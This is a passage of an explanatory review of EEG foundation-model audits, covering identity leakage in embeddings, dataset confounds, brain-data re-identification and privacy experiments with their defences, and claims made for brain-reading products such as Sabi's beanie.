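Even random numbers would show a person share above zero, because the averages of small groups differ by chance. With S people and N stretches, that share should be about (S − 1)/(N − 1). The arithmetic dataset has 36 people and 1,707 stretches, so the chance level is about 2%. LaBraM's share there was 26.8%, 13 times the chance level. The largest ratio was 89 times, for CBraMod on the Alzheimer's recordings.

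These multiples make the effect look larger than it is. On the stress recordings, people account for only about a fifth of the spread, less than on the arithmetic recordings, but the multiple is 63 to 71 because the dataset has many more stretches per person. Random numbers are also an easy baseline to beat, since neighbouring stretches of any real recording resemble each other. A simple classifier gives a more direct measure. It identified the person behind a stretch between 59% and 99.5% of the time, compared with at most 7% by guessing, and being able to identify people this way is itself a privacy risk.

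### Erasing identity

Lin and colleagues used a method called LEACE to test whether information about people's identity interferes with predicting the label. LEACE finds the directions in which people's average embeddings differ (35 directions for 36 people) and removes them while changing the embeddings as little as possible. Afterwards, a simple classifier could no longer identify people from their embeddings.

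The team then trained a new classifier to detect arithmetic, again testing on unseen people. Balanced accuracy rose by 12.0 points for LaBraM, 7.4 for REVE and 6.0 for CBraMod. LaBraM reached 87.5%, slightly above the conventional method that had beaten all three. On three further datasets with accepted markers, erasure improved every model by 4 to 27 points. On two datasets without an established marker, the change ranged from a loss of 18.4 points to a gain of 4.6.

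The gains probably arise because people's EEGs differ more from one another than each person's EEG changes when they start doing arithmetic. If someone's alpha rhythm is weak even at rest, a classifier that uses weak alpha as a sign of calculation will wrongly label their resting recordings as calculation. Subtracting each person's average removes these differences between people and keeps the change between rest and calculation.

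This is hard to do for someone new, though. The method appears to have used the averages of everyone in the dataset, including the people in the test data, all of whom had been recorded in both conditions. In practice, that amounts to calibration. Erasure also left some information about identity, since a small neural network could still identify the person from REVE's embeddings 56.4% of the time in the sleep-deprivation data and 40.0% in the stress data.

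The test can't be run on a diagnosis. Each person in the Alzheimer's dataset has one diagnosis, so erasing everything that distinguishes one person from another also erases the difference between patients and healthy volunteers.

### The smooth background of the spectrum

An EEG signal is a mixture of slow and fast fluctuations. Their strength falls off smoothly as frequency rises, and rhythms such as alpha stand out as bumps on this slope. For the strength at frequency f, the usual model is

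log strength = b − χ log f + bumps

where b sets the overall height of the background and χ its steepness. Both differ between people and stay fairly stable from one session to the next. They partly reflect the balance of excitation and inhibition in the brain, and partly features of the recording at the electrodes.

Lin and colleagues fitted this curve to every recording, divided out the background, rebuilt the signal and passed it through the models again. For LaBraM and CBraMod, a simple classifier's accuracy at identifying the person fell by 9 to 19 points on all four datasets. When they removed the bumps instead, accuracy changed by less than a point. Both versions went through the same processing, so that can't have caused the fall.

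The background carries only part of the information that identifies a person. On the arithmetic data, removing it lowered the accuracy of the classifier for CBraMod from 92.6% to about 74%, still many times better than guessing. For REVE, removing it made almost no difference. REVE differs from the other two models in at least five ways, including the error measure used in pretraining, and three models are too few to tell which difference matters.

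The pattern in CBraMod may arise because its pretraining penalises the square of each error. Slow fluctuations are the largest part of the signal, so getting them right reduces the penalty most. *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) cites a study consistent with this explanation. That study added artificial rhythms to recordings and found that the smooth background dominated the embeddings, and that the faster a rhythm was, the less trace it left.

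### What fine-tuning strengthened

Lin and colleagues found that the person share rose after training on the labels in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 10 to 63 points. The largest rise was for CBraMod on the stress recordings, from 18.5% to 81.2%. The label share rose by 0.6 to 8.4 points in all six combinations with an accepted marker, and changed by between −1.9 and +0.8 points in the other six.

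These results suggest that fine-tuning strengthens whatever directions are already prominent in the embedding. A person's identity is always prominent, so fine-tuning always strengthens it. Fine-tuning strengthens the label signal only if the pretrained model already separates the labels to some degree, which is more likely when the condition changes different people's EEG in the same way. Arithmetic changed people's EEG in a similar way, at least weakly. Sleep deprivation also shifted each person's embeddings, but in a different direction for each person. A detector of sleep loss might therefore work on the person it was calibrated on and fail on someone else.

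The 12 results are limited evidence for this account because they come from only four datasets. If the team had marked two of the four at random, those two would have had the largest label gains one time in six. The rise in the person share may also be partly an artefact. For the test on the spectral background, the team fine-tuned a separate network for each of five groups of test people and then pooled the embeddings. If it did the same here, differences between the five networks would count as differences between people.

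Fine-tuning certainly didn't do much for accuracy. It beat the frozen model in only three of the 12 combinations.

### Recognising the clinic and the equipment

Suppose a developer collects recordings from two hospitals, one of which supplies 90% of the depressed patients and the other 90% of the healthy volunteers. A classifier that detects only which hospital a recording came from will have a balanced accuracy of 90%, even on people who were not in its training data, but it will fail at a third hospital.

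EEG embeddings can contain enough information for a classifier to identify which dataset a recording came from. Zare trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of five pretrained models to tell a Western dementia dataset from a Korean one, and all five reached an AUROC of 1.000. When Zare shuffled the dataset labels, their average scores were between 0.49 and 0.51. A classifier trained on REVE's embeddings also separated two Western datasets with an AUROC of 1.000. Restricting the frequencies and rescaling every clip to remove electrical mains noise and differences in signal size lowered REVE's score on the original pair only to 0.999.

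The datasets differ in equipment, processing, population and mix of diagnoses, so it is unclear which of these differences the classifiers used. The same effect is somewhat clearer in fMRI. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) examined models pretrained on fMRI and found that, in every dataset, scanning site influenced the embeddings of one of them, BrainLM, more than diagnosis did. A classifier could also identify with 100% accuracy which of two sites a healthy volunteer came from, a result that differences in diagnosis can't explain.

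This doesn't show that any particular published diagnosis score came from a model recognising the clinic. Zare's diagnostic tests drew training and test data from the same dataset, so the models could not have raised their scores by telling datasets apart.

### Dementia in Korean recordings

Zare also tested how well the five models could sort 1,187 recordings from a hospital in Seoul into normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. None of the models' published lists of pretraining data includes this dataset. Zare compared the models with a conventional classifier that used simple features, mainly the relative strength of each brain rhythm and a few measures of waveform shape.

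| Input to the classifier | AUROC (guessing gives 0.5) |
|---|---|
| Simple features | 0.734 |
| BIOT | 0.677 |
| CBraMod | 0.669 |
| REVE | 0.568 |
| EEGMamba | 0.537 |
| LaBraM | 0.527 |

Zare then replaced REVE with an untrained copy that had random weights. In the same test, the copy scored 0.667 and the pretrained version 0.570, and the copy scored 9 to 10 points higher in each of three runs. The 61,415 hours of pretraining appear to have made REVE worse at this task.

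That reading is doubtful because the frozen REVE received the Korean recordings in volts, while versions of REVE that Zare had trained further on Western recordings received them in microvolts, as numbers a million times larger. Those versions scored about 0.70 whether the Western diagnoses were correct (0.707) or scrambled (0.704). Their final classifiers also differed from the frozen model's, so Zare warns against comparing them with it. Still, a pretrained network may do badly because its inputs are far smaller than those it was trained on. Rerunning the test with every model's inputs in the expected units would show how much of the deficit remains.

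The dataset also has no patient identifiers, so some patients probably appear in both the training and test data. Zare repeated the comparison on 172 test recordings with known overlaps removed. Simple features scored 0.717 and REVE 0.565, so the overlap doesn't explain why simple features did better. Zare declares a potential commercial interest in EEG-based biomarkers.

### Seizures, the clearest gain

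Pretraining looks most useful in Zare's test on 23 children with epilepsy. The classifier had to tell clips with a seizure from clips without one in a child it had not been trained on. Both kinds of clip came from the same recordings, so recognising the child, session or equipment would not have helped.

REVE scored 0.793, an untrained copy scored 0.691, and random combinations of the raw signal scored 0.505. When Zare shuffled the seizure labels 100 times, the average score was 0.502, and no shuffle came close to the score with the real labels. So the pretrained weights contributed something, and the result depends on the seizures.

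REVE's advantage over a good conventional method is less clear. The strongest conventional method scored 0.739, which is 5.4 points below REVE. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.4 to 11.2, so the data are compatible with no advantage, though a gain of several points is more likely. BIOT scored higher than both, at 0.875, but its pretraining data included this dataset.

Zare rescaled the voltages in every four-second clip to the same size, which removed a clue that a conventional method could have used, because seizures often produce large voltages. But REVE needs the position of each electrode, and 12 of the 18 signals were assigned a position that matched neither of the electrodes they came from. A fairer test could therefore widen or narrow the gap.

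A second positive result was also uncertain. REVE beat simple features by 9.6 points at telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, with an interval from −3.2 to 23.4. No model's advantage survived every check in any of Zare's six tasks.

### Untrained copies on other tasks

Jeon, Cho and Suh ran similar controls on five public models and one of their own in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (October 2026). With the models frozen, an untrained copy matched or beat the pretrained one for three of the six models on sleep staging and for three on emotion. On emotion, a classifier that used only the strength of five frequency bands beat all six models.

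Pretraining did help on other tasks. Five of the six pretrained models were better than their untrained copies at detecting the brain's response to a rare stimulus, by 3 to 6.5 points, and CBraMod gained 13.5 points on sleep staging. After fine-tuning on the five original benchmarks, the pretrained version scored higher on average in 23 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, but only five gains were larger than twice the variation between repeated runs. The sleep and emotion tests used single five-second windows, which is a handicap for sleep staging because technicians judge 30 seconds at a time.

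Because of a programming mistake, the filters in the team's own model passed almost nothing faster than one cycle per second, instead of the intended 2 to 100. With frozen embeddings, this model still ranked first of the six on all the tasks involving imagined movement or responses to events, even though the rhythms that change most when people imagine moving lie between 8 and 30 cycles per second. The public models' frozen embeddings therefore seem to make little of the information in those rhythms easy to extract. Fine-tuning reversed the order, so a frozen test can underrate what a model could do with further training.

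### What the audits leave open

These studies are small, so their failures are only weak evidence that there is nothing to detect. A score from 17 people, most with a single label, has a sampling error of about 12 percentage points. Even if a classifier could use EEG to detect stress 60% of the time, a test on the classroom dataset could easily fail to show it. The result does refute the claim that LaBraM had been shown to detect stress in new people with 90% accuracy.

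Finding identity in an embedding also doesn't prove that a classifier relied on it. When the test data contains only new people, the classifier can't match them to anyone in the training data, so identity can raise the score only if personal traits correlate with the label, as age did in the Alzheimer's example. In the one task where Lin and colleagues could measure the effect in their main datasets, identity lowered the score. The inflated stress result is good evidence of a shortcut under a leaky split, but the study doesn't show a model using the same shortcut on new people.

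There is also evidence that the models pick up real physiology. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) tested three models on five tasks by removing known EEG features, such as the strength of particular rhythms, from the embeddings. Performance suffered in 68.6% of the combinations tested. The features whose removal hurt performance accounted for an average of 79.3% of the models' advantage over random features, ranging from about 99% for depression to 56% for stress. This weakens the claim that the models only memorise people, although some of these features, such as rhythm strength, also differ between people. It also suggests that much of what the models use is already available to simpler methods.

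Another answer is to treat identity as an engineering problem that can be solved. Deng and colleagues added a component that separates what stays constant about a person from what varies with the task, and passed only the second part to the classifier. The component needs identity labels during training but not for new people, so it avoids the main limitation of erasure. It improved most scores across four models and six datasets, all tested on people excluded from training. CodeBrain's balanced accuracy rose by 9.2 points on mental arithmetic but by 0.4 on depression, where its AUROC fell slightly.

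That contrast is expected if the method works best for temporary states. A person can be recorded both resting and calculating, so the model can learn what changes within the same person. Someone with a lasting condition usually can't be recorded without it, so showing that a model detects the condition requires many more people or independent evidence that the signal comes from the disease.

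## Attack experiments on identity and private attributes

The identity information that inflates benchmark scores is also what some attackers want. With only unnamed recordings, an attacker can single people out, for instance by detecting that two studies recorded the same person. With a reference set of named recordings, such as a company's recordings of its customers, the attacker can attach names. To name someone who isn't in a reference set, the attacker needs another record that links the recording to that person, such as a photograph or a hospital file. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate risk that a recording collected for one task may reveal an illness, mood or intention that the task didn't need.

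### Brainprints, within a session and across sessions

To measure how distinctive people's recordings are, researchers train a classifier on recordings labelled by person, then test whether it can identify who produced new ones. Accuracy is very high when the training and test recordings come from the same session. In *Task-Preserving EEG Anonymization Using Latent Feature Masking*, Mehlman and Narayanan trained EEGNet on four public datasets and tested it on other trials from the same people. It identified the right person between 88% and 99.7% of the time. Among 105 people opening and closing their hands, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing.

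Some of that accuracy may come from the recording setup rather than the brain. During one session the cap stays in the same place and the room doesn't change, so a classifier can recognise the setup along with the person. Testing on a second session removes much of this advantage, because the researchers have to refit the cap.

Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026), in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, ran this test on two public datasets of EEG recorded while people imagined movements. They trained attack models on each person's first session and tested them on the second.

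| Dataset | People | Same session | Later session, best attacker | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCI Competition IV-2a | 9 | 99.1% | 94.4% | 11.1% |
| OpenBMI | 54 | 99.8% | 90.8% | 1.9% |

The first figure for the nine people is from Mehlman and Narayanan. The methods behind the two columns of results aren't identical, so the size of the drop is approximate, but most of the identity information clearly survives a change of session.

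These scores are for single trials lasting a few seconds, and an attacker who obtains a whole session can combine its trials. In one attack on the 54 people, accuracy rose from 82.5% with one trial to 90.7% with fifty, equivalent to recognising 49 of them. For the nine people, it rose from 88.3% to 100%.

There is less evidence about identification over months. *Bridging Privacy and Utility* (Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a system still recognised 12 people from ten seconds of EEG recorded almost a year later. That is a small group, in which a guess would be right one time in twelve. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2021) used 30 seconds of resting MEG to tell 158 people apart and found that the differences persisted over weeks. Stability also depends on the type of signal. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging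 data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) describes people's responses to single events as highly reliable but only moderately stable over time. An attacker with a year-old reference recording should therefore expect to do worse than the table suggests, though nobody seems to have measured how much worse in a large group.

### Matching people by functional MRI connectivity

The best-known fingerprinting method uses fMRI. Researchers divide the brain into regions and calculate the correlation in activity between each pair of regions during a scan. With 268 regions, this gives 35,778 correlations per person. To identify a new scan, a program compares the scan's correlations with every set in the reference data and picks the most similar one.

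Finn and colleagues (2015) tried to match 126 people across scans taken on two days. They matched more than 90% when both scans took place at rest, but between 54% and 87% when at least one took place during a task. What someone does in the scanner therefore changes the fingerprint considerably. Pernet and colleagues also cite work that matched people across separate databases, which is closer to what an attacker would need to do.

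All of these matches depend on the scanned person being in the reference set. If they aren't, the program wrongly returns the most similar person in the set, unless it has a rule for rejecting poor matches.

### An emotion model that gives away who was recorded

A model can leak identity even if its developers trained it for something else. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) trained an encoder to recognise four emotions in SEED-IV, a dataset with three sessions from each of 15 people. The encoder received only the strength of five frequency bands at each of 62 electrodes, not the waveforms. Bindra then froze the encoder, trained a linear probe to identify the person from its embeddings of sessions one and two, and tested the probe on session three.

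The probe was right 48.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing. When Bindra shuffled the names, accuracy fell to 6.6%, so the result doesn't come from the way the test was set up. Each decision used one short window. An attacker with a whole session could probably do better by pooling windows, as Muhaimin and Nagarajan did.

Bindra also removed the 12 directions in the embeddings that best separated people, which did not reduce emotion accuracy. The linear probe's accuracy at identifying people fell 18 points to about 30%. A random forest, which can use more complicated patterns, lost fewer than three points and still identified people about 34% of the time. A developer who checked only with a linear probe would have overestimated the protection.

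### Tai's audit of released embeddings

In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) tested whether embeddings shared in place of recordings are anonymous, using three EEG foundation models: BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT. The attacker receives the embeddings but not the recordings, and can train a decoder on EEG data of their own with the matching embeddings. To identify people, the attacker also needs labelled embeddings from the candidates.

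With those labels, the attacker averages each known person's embeddings and assigns a new embedding to the person whose average is nearest.

| Model | Recordings | People | Right person | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT | Hand movements | 20 | 95.0% | 5% |
| EEGPT | Hand movements | 20 | 47.3% | 5% |
| LaBraM | Hand movements | 20 | 76.0% | 5% |
| LaBraM | Sleep | 13 | 20.0% | 7.7% |

The hand-movement tests favored the attacker because the training and test windows came from the same run and seem to have overlapped. Tai used 20 windows per person, each 2,000 readings long, which don't fit end to end in a run that Mehlman and Narayanan describe as two minutes long. In a separate test that left a gap between training and test windows, BIOT's figure fell from 91.6% to 81.6%, which is still very high for 20 people. Tai's identity tests didn't use recordings from a later session.

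Sleep EEG can identify people, despite the attack's low score on sleep recordings. Fuhrmeister and colleagues trained a network directly on recordings from the same sleep collection, and it picked the right person from a group of 35 in 86% of cases. Either LaBraM's embeddings lose much of the identifying information, or the nearest-average attack is too simple to find it.

#### Spectral attributes of people the attacker has never seen

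Tai then removed the attacker's advantage of knowing the person. The decoder trained on 13 people and had to work on seven others, so there was no name to recover. It tried to reconstruct the power spectrum, meaning the strength of the signal at each frequency. Tai measured the leak as

leak = correlation(true spectrum, decoded spectrum) − the same correlation for the best control

The controls replaced the embeddings with random numbers or shuffled them. On people the decoder had never seen, the leak was 0.40 for BIOT, 0.39 for EEGPT and 0.28 for LaBraM, with all 95% confidence intervals above zero. Correlations of this size mean the decoded spectrum captured very roughly a tenth to a sixth of the variation in the real one. The leak also appeared in LaBraM's embeddings of sleeping adults, people in a vision experiment and children with epilepsy.

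Sleep, drowsiness and some diseases change the spectrum, so revealing it could expose more than the strength of someone's alpha rhythm, which few people would mind a stranger knowing. To test a more meaningful attribute, Tai trained a simple classifier to identify sleep stage from LaBraM's embeddings in five people whose data the classifier hadn't been trained on. Balanced accuracy was 50.9%, where guessing gives 20%. Benchmarks use the same procedure to show that a model is useful, and it becomes an attack only when the recipient of the embeddings wasn't supposed to know when someone was asleep.

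An attacker could use one decoder against several companies' models, provided they can run the same recordings through each. Tai trained a decoder on one model's embeddings, then fitted a linear map from a second model's embeddings to the first's, using recordings that had gone through both. The map and decoder together worked on unseen people in all six pairings, with leaks between 0.24 and 0.44.

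#### Membership tests

A membership test tries to determine whether a particular recording was in a model's training data. That could be revealing if, say, all the training data came from patients at an epilepsy clinic. Tai's strongest version had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.70 depending on the dataset, so its performance ranged from chance to weak. Tai applied it to the small classifier trained on top of the embeddings, so it provides little evidence about whether someone could work out who was in the pretraining archive.

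#### Defences that failed

Adding random noise to the embeddings worked much better against identification than against the spectral decoder. At the highest noise level, BIOT's identification rate fell to 26%, but 0.35 of the spectral leak remained. Tai offers a simplified model that shows why this can happen. If the embedding contains the spectrum with strength α and the company adds noise of variance σ², then

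correlation between true and decoded spectrum = 1 ÷ √(1 + σ²/α)

When the noise is as strong as the signal (σ² = α), the correlation is 0.71, and with four times as much noise it is 0.45. Identification by nearest average fails at lower noise levels, because the noise only has to push an embedding closer to someone else's average. Tai didn't fit this model to the real embeddings, so the model explains the pattern but doesn't predict the numbers. If each window gets new noise, an attacker with many windows from one person could average much of it away.

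The identification rate was still 77% after compressing the embeddings to 16 numbers, and 67% after deleting parts of them at random. Tai also tried differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can influence the result. At settings that kept the sleep classifier accurate, the leak didn't change. At the strictest setting, the leak fell from 0.40 to 0.12, but balanced accuracy at telling sleep from waking fell from 91% to 64%.

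The design of that last experiment guaranteed its result. The task was to tell sleep from waking, and Tai measured the leak as the accuracy of the same classifier minus that of a control, so anything that reduced the leak had to make the classifier less useful. A fairer test would have protected one attribute, such as sleep stage, while keeping the model useful for another, such as detecting seizures.

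Tai states that the audit did not recover waveforms, infer diagnoses, identify anyone missing from the reference set, or demonstrate a live attack. It does show that a company can't treat embeddings as harmless just because nobody can turn them back into a recording. Each dataset had only 10 to 23 people, so the exact figures could change considerably in a larger study.

### What anonymisation leaves behind

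Several groups have tried to remove identity from EEG before anyone shares it. Fuhrmeister and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that rewrites its input, on sleep recordings from 35 people. Training minimised

loss = a × sleep-staging error − b × identification error + c × distance from the original signal

The minus sign rewards the autoencoder when a second network fails to identify the person. That second network was already trained and kept fixed, so the autoencoder only had to learn to make that one network fail. The fixed network's accuracy fell from 86% to 3%, which is chance. But when the team trained a new network on the anonymised recordings, it identified the person 65% of the time. Sleep staging accuracy fell only from 78% to 76%.

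Mehlman and Narayanan trained the identifying network alongside their anonymiser, so the network kept adapting to it. Their system switches off parts of each recording's internal representation, with some randomness to make the process harder to reverse. They tested three attackers. The first uses a classifier trained on ordinary EEG to try to identify people in the anonymised data. The second trains on anonymised data, which may include labels for each person, and tries to identify people in ordinary EEG. The third and strongest can run their own recordings through the anonymiser, so all the data they compare is anonymised in the same way.

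Many systems that decode imagined movement use the covariance between electrodes, a table of how strongly each pair of signals varies together. Each person's tables cluster around their own average, with their own spread. Muhaimin and Nagarajan's method gives every person's cluster the same average and spread, then rebuilds the signal to match. It doesn't require training a neural network.

| Method and data | People | No protection | Easier attack | Harder attack | Guessing |
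|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmeister and colleagues, sleep | 35 | 86% | 3% | 65% | 2.9% |
| Mehlman and Narayanan, hand movements | 105 | 95.6% | 1.7% | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| Mehlman and Narayanan, imagined hand movements | 52 | 99.7% | 3.3% | 64.5% | 1.9% |
| Muhaimin and Nagarajan, imagined movements | 9 | 94.4% | 15.6% | 83.3% | 11.1% |
| Muhaimin and Nagarajan, imagined movements | 54 | 90.8% | 9.9% | 38.1% | 1.9% |

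In the last two rows, the easier attack is the best of five covariance-based attacks, and the harder one is EEGNet applied to the signal itself. The unprotected figures are for the best attacker of either kind.

In every row, the protection works far better against the easier attack. Muhaimin and Nagarajan found the reverse when they tested an older defence by Meng and colleagues (2023), which adds a small artificial signal to each person's data. It cut EEGNet's accuracy from 68.7% to 8.5% but did not weaken the covariance attacks, the best of which stayed at 90.8%. Someone who steals a dataset can try every attack, so a published claim that a method reduces identification to chance should be treated as a claim about only the attack tested.

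Keeping the anonymiser private defeats Mehlman and Narayanan's strongest attacker, who needs to process their own recordings with it. But it also prevents honest researchers from processing theirs, which makes the anonymised data less useful to them. When the team trained a classifier of hand movements on anonymised data, its accuracy dropped from 83% to 71% on ordinary EEG, but by only two points when the test data had also gone through the anonymiser.

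### The size of the crowd

In nearly all of these experiments, the attacker chooses among fewer than 110 people. Researchers can't easily measure how hard it would be to name someone from their EEG in a whole city, because no public EEG collection includes names. Head MRI is easier to study because a scan includes the shape of the face, which software can compare with photographs.

In one study described by Pernet and colleagues, commercial software used unaltered scans to match 92 to 98% of 182 people to their photographs. Hospitals and researchers therefore usually remove the face before sharing a scan, but some traces remain. Pernet and colleagues report the following results for face-removed scans from Jwa and colleagues (2024), who modelled increasingly large pools of candidates.

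| Candidates | Right person | Guessing | Advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | 9.6% | 0.64% | 15 times |
| 6,500 | 0.8% | 0.015% | 52 times |
| 865,000 | 0.03% | 0.00012% | 260 times |

The last two columns are calculated from the odds of guessing correctly, which are one in N for N people. Accuracy fell by a factor of nearly five for every tenfold increase in the number of candidates, so the advantage over guessing grows with more candidates, but the attack becomes useless. With 865,000 candidates, the software would name the right person only about three times in 10,000, which is still 260 times better than chance.

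False matches cause the same problem for EEG. Suppose a program mistakes one person for another once in every 1,000 comparisons. It would produce a false match in about one of every 19 searches among 54 people, but about 865 false matches in every search among 865,000. At best, the right person would be mixed in with the false matches.

One of Muhaimin and Nagarajan's networks identified the person behind 87.0% of EEG trials among nine people from OpenBMI, but 66.1% among all 54. Their best covariance attack reached 90.8% on both the dataset with nine people and the one with 54. A good method can therefore remain accurate with 54 people, but these results can't be extrapolated to a city with any confidence.

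Attackers can also use what they already know to narrow the list of candidates. The first row of the table applies to an employer who knows that a recording came from one of 157 staff members. Research datasets often list age, sex and medical history alongside the brain data, and Pernet and colleagues warn that a neighbour who knows someone took part in a study might identify that person's record from those details alone.

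### What the experts concluded

Pernet and colleagues, 26 specialists in brain imaging and related fields, tried to agree on how identifiable each kind of brain data is. They first listed data types and rated them from 1 (no risk) to 5 (high risk). Their ratings varied a lot, partly because some people rated the chance of attaching a name to the data and others rated the chance of telling people apart. The organisers therefore reduced the 51 suggestions to 34 data types and asked for a separate rating of each risk. Small groups then met online to settle the disputed ratings.

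| Data | Re-identification | Singling out |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered MRI or CT scan of the head | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Head scan with the face removed | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| EEG or MEG signals | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| EEG or MEG power spectrum | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Responses to events in EEG or MEG | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Connectivity from EEG or MEG | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Connectivity from fMRI | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The panel classed only unaltered head scans as identifiable. It classed 20 data types, including all the EEG types, as distinctive and 13 as low risk. The ratings apply to people without visible abnormalities of the skull or brain, and the panel stresses that a low rating doesn't mean no risk.

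The panel rates the EEG power spectrum as more distinctive than the signals, which is hard to accept because anyone who has the signals can calculate the spectrum in seconds. The signals must therefore be at least as distinctive, and a research group deciding whether to share them would do better to use the spectrum's rating of 4. The group that discussed EEG had only four members present and changed none of its ratings. The list also has no separate entry for foundation model embeddings.

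The panel's main complaint is that many papers claim "identification" or "fingerprinting" when they have shown only that people's brain data are unique. A fingerprint identifies a burglar because the police keep a database of named fingerprints, and there is no such database of brains. Legal duties depend on whether a person is identifiable, so Pernet and colleagues worry that data protection officers will read "identification" literally and block useful data sharing. The complaint is fair for the experiments in this section, because in every EEG experiment above that identified people, the attacker already had labelled recordings of those people. But the panel consists largely of researchers who want to share data, and its judgment about re-identification depends on named reference sets remaining rare.

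Muhaimin and Nagarajan are more concerned, because the more datasets developers pool for pretraining, the more recordings an attacker has to compare. Linking two sessions doesn't reveal a name, but it lets someone combine the health details from one study with the age and location from another, which may be enough to identify the person. Tai points to a more immediate case, a service that stores embeddings for its enrolled users and could link a later embedding to one of them. A headband company with customer accounts would have a named reference set from the start.

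The two positions can be reconciled because Pernet and colleagues are mostly concerned with a researcher who downloads a public dataset and has nothing to match it against. They accept that their ratings may need revising as reference datasets grow. Their low re-identification rating is already wrong for a company, an employer or anyone who obtains a leaked customer database.

### Probing what a person recognises

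Unlike the passive attacks described so far, another kind shows people items and measures whether they recognise them. When a rare or meaningful item appears in a stream of irrelevant ones, the brain produces a positive voltage, the P300, about 300 milliseconds or more later. The experimenter shows each item many times, averages the responses and looks for the item whose response stands out.

In *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain–Computer Interfaces*, Martinovic and colleagues (2012) tried to extract private information from volunteers wearing inexpensive consumer headsets by showing them pictures of things like bank cards, PIN digits, faces and places. Muhaimin and Nagarajan cite the experiment as evidence that credentials and personal associations can be inferred from brain signals, but the attack only reduced the uncertainty about the answer, by roughly 15 to 40% on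 average. With ten equally likely digits, a 15% reduction leaves an attacker about as uncertain as if there were seven, and a 40% reduction as if there were four. That would help a thief with several attempts at a PIN, but the top guess would still usually be wrong.

Police researchers had been using the same response for decades in concealed-information tests. The examiner shows a suspect details that only the culprit should know, such as the murder weapon, mixed with plausible alternatives. Laboratory studies with cooperative volunteers have often detected most of the "guilty" participants. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2004) taught volunteers to respond secretly to some of the irrelevant items, for example by wiggling a toe. This made those items meaningful too, and the detection rate fell from 82% to 18% in one version of the test and from 92% to 50% in another.

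Rosenfeld's group later designed a version to resist such tricks. An independent study by Lukács and colleagues (2016) supported the earlier findings but found weaknesses. So the response is real and repeatable, and a person who knows how the test works can interfere with it, but a gamer who doesn't know that a game is testing them would have no reason to try.

Recognition tests, like the decoders that pick words from a list, are limited to answers chosen beforehand. The attacker has to guess these answers and get the person to look at them repeatedly while wearing the electrodes. A positive result shows only that an item stood out. A weapon, for example, could stand out to a suspect who had read about it in a newspaper. Foundation models may make the response easier to detect, since five of the six that Jeon, Cho and Suh tested detected it better than untrained copies did. That could reduce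 the number of repetitions an attacker needs, but the attacker would still have to choose what to show.

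## Products and company claims

Outside the laboratory, the evidence consists of product announcements, press interviews, user agreements, regulators' clearances and court rulings. These can show what companies collect, sell and promise, but not whether their inferences are correct. A headband will display a focus score whether or not the score tracks focus, and the wearer has no second measurement to check it against. If no test of a company's claim has been published, the only way to judge the claim is to look at the most similar published experiment.

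### Sabi's beanie

Sabi, a startup in Palo Alto, California, is developing a knitted hat lined with EEG sensors. *Silicon Valley Startup Debuts Brain-Reading Wearable Beanie* (Jungco, 2026) describes the hat as decoding internal speech. According to New Atlas' *This mind-reading beanie could make keyboards obsolete*, the wearer thinks of what to type and the text appears at about 30 words per minute. In spring 2026, the company planned to start selling the hat by the end of the year.

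A decoding speed means little without an error rate. The EEG-to-text models that Jo and colleagues tested produced fluent sentences equally well from EEG and from random numbers. The published results closest to Sabi's claim are poor. With EEG, Meta's typing decoder got about two-thirds of characters wrong even though the volunteers were moving their fingers. Csaky and colleagues could not decode imagined words from recordings made outside the skull, even with only five words to choose from.

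Sabi would presumably answer that it has far more data. New Atlas, citing Wired, puts the training set at about 100,000 hours from 100 volunteers. If that figure is right, each volunteer averaged 1,000 hours, or four hours every working day for a year. That is nearly six times the 175 hours that Sato and colleagues recorded from one person.

If decoding kept improving with more data as it did in the silent-reading study by Marquardt and colleagues, 1,000 hours from one person would raise the decoder's advantage over shuffled EEG from about 10 percentage points to about 17. That advantage is in how often the right word appears in a list of ten guesses, so the decoder would still be a long way from letting someone type. Pooling data from 100 people might do better than this trend, and Sabi's hardware is different, but the company would need to show the improvement.

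The company claims up to 100,000 sensors, each smaller than a lentil. Spread over the area a hat covers, they would be less than a millimetre apart. The skull blurs the brain's electrical activity over centimetres, so neighbouring sensors would record nearly the same brain signal. Averaging their readings would reduce the noise that each sensor adds, which is useful in a hat with no conductive gel, but it would not recover the detail that the skull blurs.

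The hat could also work largely by detecting muscle activity. People who talk to themselves silently often make tiny movements of the face and throat, and electrodes on the head pick up the muscle signals. Another startup, AlterEgo, uses these signals openly. It calls its wearable "near-telepathic", but Quittner explains in *'Near Telepathic' Wearable Lets You Communicate Silently With Devices* that the device detects faint neuromuscular signals when the wearer internally verbalises words, not brain activity. Headphones from a company called Tacit, described in TechSpot's *This startup is building headphones that allow you to talk to AI* (2026), read mouth movements. A hat that relied on muscles might still work well for typing, but it would be much less of a threat to private thought, since a person can keep their face still.

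Sabi says it encrypts recordings before sending them to its servers and trains its model on encrypted signals. Encryption protects users from someone who intercepts the data on the way, but not from whoever runs the decoder, because the decoder outputs the text the user was thinking of.

### BrainLLM

In December 2026 Sabi launched BrainLLM, which lets visitors ask questions about the brain recordings of six people. The company published no accuracy figures or test protocol at launch. Visitors can't check the answers, because they don't know what the six people were doing or thinking during the recordings.

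How believable a product's answer is depends on the question. EEG models can readily infer whether someone was awake or asleep, even without training on that person's recordings. Inferring which words someone was silently reading is at the edge of what anyone has shown, even with many hours of that person's recordings. No published result has shown that a model can infer someone's private thoughts from recordings made outside the skull.

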